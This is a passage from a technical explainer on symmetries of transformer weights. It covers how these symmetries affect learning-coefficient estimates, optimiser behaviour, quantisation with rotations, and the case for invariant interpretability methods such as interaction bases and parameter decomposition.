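The sum is over the n training inputs. For language models, they suggest comparing output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The original weights always minimise L_B, even if training stopped early. Any other weights with zero behavioural loss give the same outputs as the original weights on the training data. Having the same outputs is a stricter condition than having the same training loss, so the learning coefficient of L_B is at least as large as that of the training loss.

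Gauge directions are flat for the behavioural loss whatever the data, but L_B can also be flat in directions that depend on the data.

For the third problem, Bushnaq and colleagues stop at a chosen loss scale ε instead of taking the limit:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε

The paper's example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. The fourth-order term dominates at coarse scales and the quadratic term at fine scales. The dominant term changes at w = c, where the two are equal and the loss is 2c⁴. (The paper places this change near c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip.) With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.25 at a loss of about 1, ⅓ at 0.0002 and almost 0.5 at 0.000001.

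This matters for attention heads because trained weights rarely have exactly low rank. If some singular values of a QK matrix are tiny but not zero, the learning coefficient in the limit ε → 0 is that of a full-rank head, but at a loss scale well above the squares of those singular values, λ(ε) is close to the low-rank value.

The effective parameter count is twice the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss at the chosen scale ε. For the head in the example, it is 94,208 at full rank and 71,424 for balanced factors of rank 32, out of 98,304 parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network without redundancy would need this many parameters. How to choose ε is an open problem, but they suggest matching it to the question, for example by using the typical difference between networks trained from different seeds.

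### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact formulas exist for only a few kinds of model, so researchers usually estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near θ*. Lau and colleagues sample with a probability density proportional to

exp(−τL(θ) − (γ/2)|θ − θ*|²), with τ = n/log n

where L is the training loss on n examples. Their estimate is τ times the amount by which the average sampled loss exceeds L(θ*). To generate samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step.

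The term with γ keeps the samples near θ*. Many orbits are unbounded, like the hyperbola, so without this term a sampler could drift along one indefinitely. The term also biases the estimate. A direction in which the loss is ½hu² contributes

½ · τh/(τh + γ)

and a free direction contributes nothing. If τh is much larger than γ in every quadratic direction, the total is (N − N_free)/2, as it should be. With 100,000 examples and γ = 1, however, a direction with h = 0.001 contributes 0.45 instead of 0.5, and one with h = 0.0001 contributes only 0.23. Gauge transformations change these curvatures, so the estimate is not exactly invariant. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the method gives the right coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved it.

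A separate problem is that uneven scaling slows the sampler. Its steps must be small enough for the sharpest direction, which rescaling can make arbitrarily sharp, and with such small steps it would take a very long time to explore the other directions.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested whether the local learning coefficient is invariant by rescaling two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks in opposite directions. The estimate stayed the same across eight orders of magnitude in the scale factor. But they had set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which someone analysing an unfamiliar network could not do. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the coefficient is invariant than that the standard sampler is.

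*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares five samplers that adjust to the loss in different ways. It tests them on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without activation functions and whose learning coefficients are known exactly. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, performed best in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. Many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where that sampler's average error was close to zero.

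Adapting the step size separately for each weight can compensate for rescaled neurons, but it cannot fully compensate for a general matrix A, because A mixes weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland applied random invertible matrices between the layers of their test networks, but they chose matrices that kept the weights numerically well behaved. Their benchmark therefore does not show how the samplers perform after extreme transformations.

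The samplers' errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones, while the RMSProp version overestimated it at typical solutions. Existing proofs that SGLD converges do not cover these networks, because the proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the origin. Even the two-weight network violates this condition, since its loss is a polynomial of degree four.

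Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated coefficients for individual attention heads in a four-layer language model during training. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly by returning invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong ones. Nobody knows the true coefficients of these heads, so this test measures the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy.

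## What training and quantisation do with the freedom

Two settings on the same orbit compute the same function, but the same change to their weights can make them compute different functions. In the two-weight network, adding 0.01 to both weights changes the output of (2, 3) from 6x to 6.05x, but changes the output of the equivalent setting (0.002, 3000) from 6x to 36x. Training changes the weights at every step, and storing them in fewer bits adds rounding errors, so the results of both depend on where the network lies on its orbit.

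### What gradient descent conserves

Let G_Q and G_K be the gradients of the loss with respect to W_Q and W_K, and let G_M be its gradient with respect to the QK matrix. In a head without RoPE or biases, the two factors affect the loss only through their product, so the chain rule gives

G_Q = G_M W_K, G_K = G_M^T W_Q

Multiplying the first equation on the left by W_Q^T gives W_Q^T G_M W_K. Transposing the second and multiplying it on the right by W_K gives the same matrix, so

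W_Q^T G_Q = G_K^T W_K

*Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) derives the identity this way and confirms it numerically to within 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The identity means that the gradient is perpendicular to every direction along the orbit.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that dW_Q/dt = −G_Q and dW_K/dt = −G_K. The product rule then gives

d(W_Q^T W_Q)/dt = −(W_Q^T G_Q + G_Q^T W_Q)

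d(W_K^T W_K)/dt = −(G_K^T W_K + W_K^T G_K)

By the identity and its transpose, the two right-hand sides are equal. The difference

Δ = W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K

therefore stays constant throughout training. Δ is zero for balanced factors and otherwise measures how far they are from balance.

Training the two-weight network conserves a² − b². If the weights start at (4, 1) and the network is trained to compute 6x, a² − b² stays at 15 and the weights end at (4.14, 1.45). If they start at (2, 2), they end at (√6, √6). Training conserves similar quantities for other freedoms, such as W_V^T W_V − W_O W_O^T for values and outputs, and the squared length of the up vector minus that of the output vector for a SwiGLU neuron. For a head with RoPE, it conserves only |u_k|² − |v_k|² for each plane.

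Real training takes finite steps, and a gradient step of size η changes Δ by η²(G_Q^T G_Q − G_K^T G_K). In the two-weight network with an output error of e, this multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², so small steps slowly reduce the imbalance. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain the general pattern in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*. To leading order, gradient descent on L follows gradient flow on L + (η/4)|∇L|². Rescaling the weights changes the extra term but rotating them does not, so finite steps favour some scales over others but do not favour any particular rotation.

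### Weight decay and the nuclear norm

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Written as a penalty on the loss, it is (μ/2)(|W_Q|² + |W_K|²), which adds −μW_Q and −μW_K to the rates of change above. Δ then obeys dΔ/dt = −2μΔ, so it decays exponentially and gradient flow approaches balance.

The penalty also favours QK matrices of low rank. Let the QK matrix have the singular value decomposition U S V^T, with singular values s_i. For any pair of factors,

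Σ s_i = tr(U^T W_Q W_K^T V) ≤ |U^T W_Q| |V^T W_K| ≤ |W_Q| |W_K| ≤ ½(|W_Q|² + |W_K|²)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, the second holds because multiplying by U^T or V^T cannot increase a norm, and the third is the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. All three are equalities for the balanced factors U S^½ and V S^½, so the smallest possible penalty for a given QK matrix is μ Σ s_i. The sum of a matrix's singular values is its nuclear norm, so applying weight decay to the factors has the same minimum as training the product directly with a nuclear-norm penalty, provided the product's rank is at most d_h.

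This penalty can set weak channels to exactly zero. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to a target matrix with singular values 5, 1 and 0.1, and μ is 0.2. The product M that minimises loss plus penalty has singular values 4.8, 0.8 and 0. A penalty of (μ/2)|M|² on M itself would give 4.17, 0.83 and 0.08, so M would keep full rank. With RoPE, the smallest penalty is μ times the sum of |u_k||v_k| over the planes, so weight decay can set whole planes to zero.

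These results hold for gradient descent on the penalised loss, but most language models are trained with AdamW. Its base optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. AdamW applies weight decay separately from this step, so it does not minimise the penalised loss. Kim also notes that a decay step multiplies both matrices by the same number, which leaves the ratio of their norms unchanged. Under gradient flow, the loss gradient then restores the product without changing Δ, so the norms even out. Adam's updates do not conserve Δ, so they can create new imbalance. In Pythia 410M, Kim found that the norms of the query and key matrices drifted apart during training by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers.

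### Equivalent weights that train differently

Suppose two copies of a model differ only in that one has W_Q multiplied by c and W_K divided by c. The larger W_Q has a gradient c times smaller, but its update would have to be c times larger to keep the copies equivalent. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim proved that no standard optimiser does this when both copies use the same learning rate. Gradient descent makes the update c times smaller, and Adam leaves it about the same.

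The theorem covers optimisers that update each matrix using only its own gradient history, plus weight decay. It applies whenever the update grows with the gradient, doesn't depend on the gradient's size, or stays bounded as the gradient vanishes. It need not apply to a rule that combines both gradients. For example, multiplying each matrix's gradient by the squared norm of the other matrix's gradient gives updates that scale correctly.

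Kim illustrates the problem with one step of Adam on the loss (ab)²/2. The step lowers both weights by the learning rate η, whether it starts from (1, 1) or the equivalent (c, 1/c), so the products differ afterwards by η(c + 1/c − 2). With η = 0.001, the product falls from 1 to 0.998 when the step starts from (1, 1), and to 0.900 when c = 100. When c = 10,000, the product overshoots zero and reaches −9, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 40.5.

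To test the effect on language models, Kim trained a model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps from each of seven seeds. Kim then reset the optimiser and continued each checkpoint for 5,000 steps in four versions. Three versions began with a rescaling by a factor of e^(0.2ℓ) in layer ℓ, which changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001.

| Continuation | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
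| Original checkpoint | 20.84 |
| Rescaled | 24.62 |
| Rescaled, then fully rebalanced every 50 steps | 20.85 |
| Rescaled, then partly rebalanced every 50 steps | 20.85 |

The rescaling raised the final perplexity by 3.78 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across seeds. Rebalancing, which gives the two matrices of each pair equal norms without changing the function, removed almost all of that increase.

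Without an imposed imbalance, Kim found no benefit from rebalancing. A 101-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 22.88 without rebalancing and 22.91 with it. At the end of ordinary training, that model's query and key norms differed by only about 16%, compared with a factor of about 20 after a deliberate rescaling. The experiments therefore show the effects of a large imbalance, but not that ordinary training produces one.

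If two networks differ only by a rotation inside an attention head, gradient descent updates them equivalently, but Adam does not, because it squares each gradient entry separately. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the gradient is (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates.

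Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this on two-layer transformers learning addition modulo 47. In each experiment, Singh trained two copies of a model on the same data in the same order, after rotating the queries and keys of every head in one copy. In the controls, Singh added noise of size 10⁻⁷ to the weights instead. With Adam, the outputs of the rotated and unrotated copies differed after the first step by about ten thousand times more than in the controls. By the end of training, their QK matrices differed by 56%. With gradient descent, the two copies stayed as close as those in the controls.

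This dependence on coordinates affects which solution Adam finds. Singh tested nine optimisers on recovering a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. Across three seeds, the four optimisers that treat rotated factors equivalently all recovered it more accurately than the five that do not. Adam averaged a relative error of 0.570, against 0.201 for a version that uses one shared scale for all weights. A third version, with one scale per row of each factor, restores the rotation symmetry but keeps unequal step sizes. Its error of 0.461 suggests that breaking the symmetry accounts for about 30% of Adam's disadvantage on this task.

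### Optimisers built around the symmetries

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* changes Adam's update so that it transforms correctly along the orbit. It splits each gradient into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. It then uses one scale for each orbit direction and applies Adam's per-coordinate scales only to the perpendicular part, in coordinates that turn with the weights.

The paper reports results for a 12-layer language model trained far past the point of overfitting on 10 million tokens. With three seeds, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 for the modified Adam and 5.88 for AdamW. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100, also with three seeds, reached a validation loss of 1.71 with the modified Adam and 2.12 with AdamW. The paper also tests a similar modification of Muon, an optimiser that sets all nonzero singular values of each update to 1, on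 a 24-layer arithmetic model. Ten of 11 seeds eventually generalised to unseen problems, compared with none for ordinary Muon. The models are small and the language model was deliberately overtrained, so these results are weak evidence about standard pretraining.

*ARO*, from Microsoft Research, reports results at a larger scale. Its optimiser rotates each gradient matrix into coordinates chosen according to the update rule, computes the update there, and rotates it back. In models with up to 8 billion active parameters, it trained 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW and 1.1 to 1.15 times as efficiently as Muon. The paper relates the method to moving the weights along their orbit before a step and back afterwards, but it presents symmetry as a hypothesis for why the method works, and the speed-up is not direct evidence for it.

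### Preferred axes in the residual stream

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream often have values many times larger than the rest, even though the architecture allows any rotation of the stream and so gives no obvious reason for features to concentrate in particular coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value.

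They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. In randomly chosen coordinates, the entries of a stream vector should be roughly normally distributed. The kurtosis of the model's stream vectors was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors. The large values were therefore specific to the coordinates in which the weights were stored.

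Elhage and colleagues then tested several possible causes:

- LayerNorm depends on the choice of coordinates. Replacing it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain did not remove the outliers.
- Floating-point rounding could favour certain axes. However, rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss.
- The layers might need the stream's axes. To test this, the researchers trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original. The outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates used by the layers.
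- In another model, every connection to the stream had its own random rotation. It also performed as well, and the outliers almost vanished, which suggests that they build up when many layers share the same axes.

The researchers suspected Adam by elimination, but they did not claim to have proved it. Later experiments tested this directly. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model and found no preferred axes when stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but rotated the gradients before computing their averages, which effectively eliminated the outliers. The second test is more specific because it changes Adam's coordinates but keeps its adaptive steps.

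*S2D* (2026) reviews several such results and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are mainly a preventable effect of AdamW, although it regards the underlying directions as meaningful. Even if the outliers are unnecessary, the coordinates can still matter to training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that some rotations of the parameter space make Adam perform worse, while others preserve or improve its performance. The rotations in the 2023 experiments may have done no harm because they affected only the connections to the stream.

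### Rotating before rounding

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. A simple 4-bit scheme divides a vector by a scale that makes its largest entry 7, then rounds every entry to an integer. One outlier makes the scale large, so the small entries round to zero.

A rotation can spread the outlier over all the coordinates before quantisation. The example uses a 4 by 4 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, divided by 2 to make it a rotation or reflection.

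| | Original coordinates | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (7, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2) | (3.65, 3.05, 3.75, 3.55) |
| Scale | 1 | 0.54 |
| Stored integers | (7, 0, 0, 0) | (7, 6, 7, 7) |
| Recovered vector, in original coordinates | (7, 0, 0, 0) | (7.23, 0.27, −0.27, 0.27) |
| Squared error | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Rounding acts on each coordinate separately and does not commute with rotation, so the choice of coordinates affects the output of a quantised model.

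*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotations by Hadamard matrices with random signs to quantise the weights, activations and stored keys and values of Llama-2 models to 4 bits. It folded the normalisation gains into the weights and rotated the whole residual stream, which adds no work when the model runs. The value and output matrices of each head can absorb another rotation. The MLP's activation function and RoPE prevent the weights from absorbing the other rotations, so the model must apply those to its neuron outputs, queries and keys as it runs.

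For Llama-2 7B, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10, compared with 8.87 for the best earlier method tested at the same precision without grouping. For the 70B model, it rose from 3.32 to 3.79, and average accuracy on six tasks fell from 77.1% to 76.0%. In tests on single transformer blocks of the 70B model, the method processed prompts up to 3.33 times faster and used up to 3.89 times less memory when generating text.

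A random rotation spreads outliers without regard to the data. In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra instead learn rotations for the values and MLP neurons during a short period of further training. They add a penalty on large rotated activations, but the penalty changes only the rotations, so the weights are still trained on the ordinary language-modelling loss. They use only rotations partly because weight decay is not invariant under general invertible matrices.

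The next table compares perplexities after quantisation. The control model had the same further training but no learned rotation.

| Model and precision | Original | Control | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights | 25.62 | 27.69 | 16.76 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights and activations | 187.8 | 199.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, 4-bit weights | 11.16 | 13.22 | 5.45 |
| Llama-2 7B, 4-bit weights and activations | 8.22 | 9.25 | 6.73 |

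The activations in the table have a separate scale for each group of 128 coordinates. With only one scale per token, perplexity stayed above 1,000 for both models. The MLP rotation also remains an extra operation, which added 3.2–5.1% to the MLP's running time.

Lower perplexity did not always improve performance on tasks. With 4-bit weights and activations, Qwen's average accuracy on five reasoning tests rose from 39.95% in the control to 42.25%, but Llama's fell from 60.86% to 59.40%. Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens, so their figures are not comparable with those of Ashkboos and colleagues, and they do not show whether a learned rotation works better than a random one.

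## Whether only invariant quantities can explain a network

Training and rounding depend on where a network lies on its orbit, but the function it computes does not. This suggests an argument that only invariants can explain a network:

1. An explanation of what a network computes should not change when the computation stays the same.
2. A gauge transformation changes the weights but not the computation.
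3. So if a gauge transformation can make a claim true or false, the claim is about how the weights describe the computation, not about the computation itself.

In the two-weight network, the claim that the first weight is smaller than the second is not invariant, because it holds at (2, 3) and fails at the equivalent setting (6, 1). Yao and colleagues defend a version of the argument that only invariant quantities can explain a network, applied to internal representations.

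### A checkpoint is one definite object

Training produces one particular set of weights, with definite lengths and angles, even if other sets lie on the same orbit. People who raise this objection reject premise 1 as too narrow because they want to explain the trained model itself, not only its computation.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a checkpoint is a fact, but reply that geometry which varies along the orbit is a property of the weights together with the procedure that produced them. Researchers must show that such geometry is stable across seeds and runs before attributing it to anything more general than one training run, and they rarely do.

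Weight geometry that recurs in every training run still would not explain the network's output. Under gradient flow, weight decay moves the query and key matrices towards balance in every run, so their equal norms could be a reliable fact about training. But the equal norms can't explain why a head attends to one token more than another, because multiplying the query matrix by a constant and dividing the key matrix by it makes the norms unequal without changing the attention.

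An analyst can sometimes make a gauge-dependent measurement invariant by first converting the weights to a canonical form. In the worked example with singular values 36 and 9, the longest column of the stored W_Q has length 9.5, which is arbitrary. After conversion to balanced SVD factors, the longest column has length 6 for every head on the orbit. This length is just the square root of the QK matrix's largest singular value.

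### Two algorithms for one function

Another objection, to premise 2, is that the argument proves too much. The definition of a gauge freedom guarantees only equal outputs, and if equal outputs meant equal computations, two different algorithms for the same function would count as the same computation.

For example, a small network with two ReLU neurons and a direct connection from input to output can compute the absolute value of x in two ways:

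|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

|x| = −x + 2 ReLU(x)

The first network uses one neuron for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The second negates the input and uses a single neuron to correct the result for positive inputs. An explanation of how the networks work should distinguish them.

It is better to treat two transformers as equivalent only when an architectural symmetry relates them, because these symmetries preserve the intermediate steps as well as the output. Two transformers related by a gauge transformation have the same attention weights on every input, and their neurons have the same activations up to fixed scales. Their queries, keys, values and stream vectors differ only by fixed changes of coordinates or by parts that a later step cancels.

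Yao and colleagues' framework similarly requires that a weight change acts on a representation only if one rule converts the old activations into the new ones for every input. No invertible rule does this for the two absolute-value networks if the second network's unused neuron has zero weights. The first network's neurons output (0, 0) at x = 0 and (0, 3) at x = −3, while the second's output (0, 0) for both inputs. Premise 2 therefore still holds under a stricter meaning of "computation" that includes the intermediate steps.

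The boundary is less clear at special weight settings. Suppose the second network's unused neuron keeps its input weight of −1 and only its output weight is zero. A continuous family of weights then joins the two networks. Each step along it subtracts t from the direct connection, adds t to the first neuron's output weight and subtracts t from the second's. This leaves the output unchanged only because the neurons have opposite input weights, so it is not a symmetry of the architecture in general. The same problem arises for heads with equal QK matrices, which can exchange parts of their OV matrices.

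Yao and colleagues let an analyst count more representations as equivalent than the architecture requires, so the argument does not determine whether to treat these special families as one mechanism or several.

### Facts about training and rounding

A third objection is that gauge-dependent claims matter even if both premises are true. Fine-tuning and rounding can affect equivalent models differently, and anyone who deploys a model needs to know how these changes will affect it.

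The best reply is to limit the conclusion to explanations of the function the network currently computes. Fine-tuning and rounding change that function, so predicting their effects is a different question, and fewer changes to the weights leave its answer the same. The table shows this for the queries and keys of a head without RoPE.

| Question | Changes that make no difference | A suitable measurement |
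|---|---|---|
| What does the head compute now? | any invertible A | singular values of the QK matrix |
| How will gradient descent change it? | rotations and reflections | singular values of W_Q |
| How will Adam change it? | reordering coordinates and flipping their signs | largest absolute entry of W_Q |
| How will rounding change it, with one scale per matrix? | reordering coordinates and flipping their signs | largest absolute entry of W_Q |

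The singular values of W_Q thus matter for the head's further training, but they cannot explain its present output.

### Invariant but unreadable

The remaining objection, which is consistent with both premises, is that invariance is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. A head's QK matrix in GPT-2 small is the same for every choice of A, but nobody can understand the head by reading its 589,824 entries. Multiplying the matrix by the embedding on both sides also removes the dependence on the stream's coordinates, but gives a table of about 2.5 billion token pairs.

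Invariance can rule out a bad explanation, but it doesn't determine which features, or recognisable properties, a person could use to understand the computation. An activation function can single out the axes that correspond to individual neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so these axes may not match such features.

Choosing features therefore requires a further assumption. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, represent each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Yao and colleagues point out that the reconstruction stays the same if an invertible matrix mixes the coefficients and its inverse mixes the directions. A penalty that favours sparse coefficients rules out all such changes except reordering and sign changes. The preference for sparsity comes from a hypothesis about how networks represent information, not from the symmetries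 of the architecture.

### Are more invariant representations easier to interpret?

Bushnaq and colleagues, who proposed the behavioural loss, argue that parameters with no effect on the output obscure the structure of the computation. They suggest that a representation invariant to more reparameterisations should therefore be easier to interpret.

Besides gauge freedom, their proposal covers freedoms that exist only on the training data. These arise when a layer's activations are linearly dependent, when the gradients passed back to it are linearly dependent, or when several ReLU neurons are always active on the same inputs.

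Suppose three activations satisfy f₃ = f₁ + f₂ on all the training data, and the next layer computes 2f₁ + f₂ + 3f₃. The expression 5f₁ + 4f₂ gives the same result on that data without using f₃. Bushnaq and colleagues show that one can remove at least one interaction between layers of a ReLU network for every free direction, other than ordinary rescaling, that comes from dependent activations or from neurons that are always active together.

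This supports a link between degeneracy and sparse interactions, but it does not show that the sparse version is unique. The expression 5f₃ − f₂ is equally short and removes f₁ instead, so which interaction is missing depends on an arbitrary choice.

Their Interaction Basis avoids this choice. Let f be the row vector of a layer's activations and g the column of gradients of one output with respect to them. Define two averages over the data, with M also summed over the outputs:

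G = mean of f^T f, M = mean of g g^T

G measures how much the activations vary, and M how strongly the output responds to them. If an invertible matrix R changes f to fR, it changes g to R⁻¹g, so

GM → (R^T G R)(R⁻¹ M R^−T) = R^T (GM) R^−T

The eigenvalues of GM stay the same. The Interaction Basis uses coordinates in which G and M are both diagonal. If the eigenvalues are distinct, these coordinates are the same for every R, apart from signs. A direction with a variance of 100 but no effect on the output has an eigenvalue of zero, so the method drops it, whereas principal component analysis might rank it first.

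*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests a version that uses gradients of the next layer instead of the final output. It compares this version with PCA, which is invariant only under rotations, so the comparison tests the hypothesis fairly directly.

| Models | Sparser interactions than PCA | More interpretable than PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Five transformers trained on modular addition | attention in all five, MLP in three | fewer irrelevant features, but no consistent gain in features with a single meaning |
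| Five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 | every layer of every model | isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction |
| GPT-2 small | slightly, in some layers | no |

The result for image classifiers is the most convincing. In one classifier, the researchers set the value along the animal–vehicle direction to the average for each image's true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. In GPT-2 small, they could interpret the first four directions, which tracked a token's position, but not most of the others. The interactions also remained fairly dense.

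Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because it allows no more features than the layer has dimensions. If so, the failure does not refute the hypothesis. However, they found the features of sparse autoencoders subjectively easier to interpret than the method's, even though the autoencoders' reconstruction loss is invariant only under rotations, reflections and shifts. This informal comparison suggests that allowing enough features matters more than increasing invariance.

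### Interference between features

Even when the features are known and the weights between them are invariant, a large weight may have no useful role. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a stream of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation, so multiplying its matrices gives exact "virtual weights" between the units at either end of a path. For the direct path from the current token to the next-token scores, the virtual weights are the entries of W_E W_U, which is invariant by the contraction rule.

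When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it must predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model override this weight, and whatever small effect it has makes the predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight between interpretable units an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such weights arise because the residual stream is narrow. The table W_E W_U has 16.8 million entries, but a product with inner width 256 has only about 2.0 million independent dimensions after subtracting the gauge freedom. Training therefore cannot set every entry separately, and improving one connection can create an unwanted weight elsewhere.

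They measure each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness estimates how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. For a direct weight w towards a token with probability p, this is half the average of

w² p(1 − p)

over the training text, counting zero wherever the source token is absent. A large weight towards a very unlikely token therefore has little effect. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

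Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so reading only the largest weights can be misleading. Effectiveness was a better guide, since removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

But this still leaves too many weights to read. Writing out all the virtual weights expands the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, so even 15% of them is about 50 million. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights could account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that would still be about 8 million weights, more than the original model has. They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient, and that finding a better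 set of features is the most promising next step.

The model is tiny, and some of its MLP features have several meanings. But the "utions" example doesn't depend on those features, because it connects one token directly to another. The example shows that an invariant can accurately describe part of the computation and still mislead someone looking for the network's useful mechanisms.

### Parameter decomposition

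Parameter-decomposition methods look for mechanisms by splitting a network's weights into simple parts, only a few of which are needed on any input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require the parts to add up to the network's actual weights. They call this stricter than matching the network's behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave in the same way. Their requirement therefore ties the decomposition to the checkpoint's particular weights.

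Requiring the parts of each weight matrix to add up to that matrix does not by itself make the mechanisms gauge-dependent. If a transformation changes W_Q to W_Q A, multiplying every part of W_Q by A gives parts that add up to the new matrix. Once the other matrices and their parts change to match, removing the same parts has the same effect on the output as before. The ranks of the parts also stay the same.

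The training objective can still lead to different parts for equivalent weights. To encourage parts of low rank, Braun and colleagues penalise a sum of powers of the singular values of the raw matrices. Suppose the power is ½ and a part has one singular value of 1 in each of W_Q and W_K, so its penalty is 2. Scaling W_Q by 10 and W_K by 1/10 raises the penalty to 3.48, although the part has the same effect. Balancing the factors before the decomposition would remove this dependence on scale.

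*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses a method that depends less on the gauge. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts v_c u_c, where the column v_c reads from the matrix's input and the row u_c gives the output direction. The main losses depend on the model's outputs and on how many parts it needs, which can stay the same along an orbit. An auxiliary penalty on the squared size of leftover weights is invariant under rotations but not under a general A. The network that predicts which parts are needed takes activations as input, and their coordinates can also change with the gauge.

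Interpreting the parts requires the same care as interpreting the original weights. Multiplying u_c by a number and dividing v_c by it leaves the part unchanged, so Bushnaq and colleagues measure a part's activation on an input x as |u_c|(x v_c). This removes the freedom that the factorisation introduced, but |u_c| still depends on A if the part belongs to W_Q, so it is safe to compare one part's activations across inputs but not the activations of different query parts.

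Many of the attention parts they found span several heads. Each head has its own invertible A, which cannot turn a nonzero vector into zero. Whether a part of W_Q extends into a head is therefore invariant, but how much of its length lies in each head can change.

A decomposition can also add up to the network's weights without capturing its mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate part for every training example, where each part reproduces the network's output on its own example alone. One leftover part makes the total equal the real weights. This decomposition is a lookup table and gives no information about how the network works. To exclude it, they require that removing any combination of unneeded parts, fully or partially, preserve the output.

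They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Keeping only those parts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The outputs diverged from the original by 0.83 nats when a 20-step search looked for the most damaging removals of supposedly unneeded parts. With 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2 nats. The parts therefore meet the requirement only approximately. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to larger models, including Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b.

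Parameter decomposition chooses parts partly for their simplicity, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Turner and colleagues expect the parts to interfere with each other because they pass information through the same narrow residual stream.
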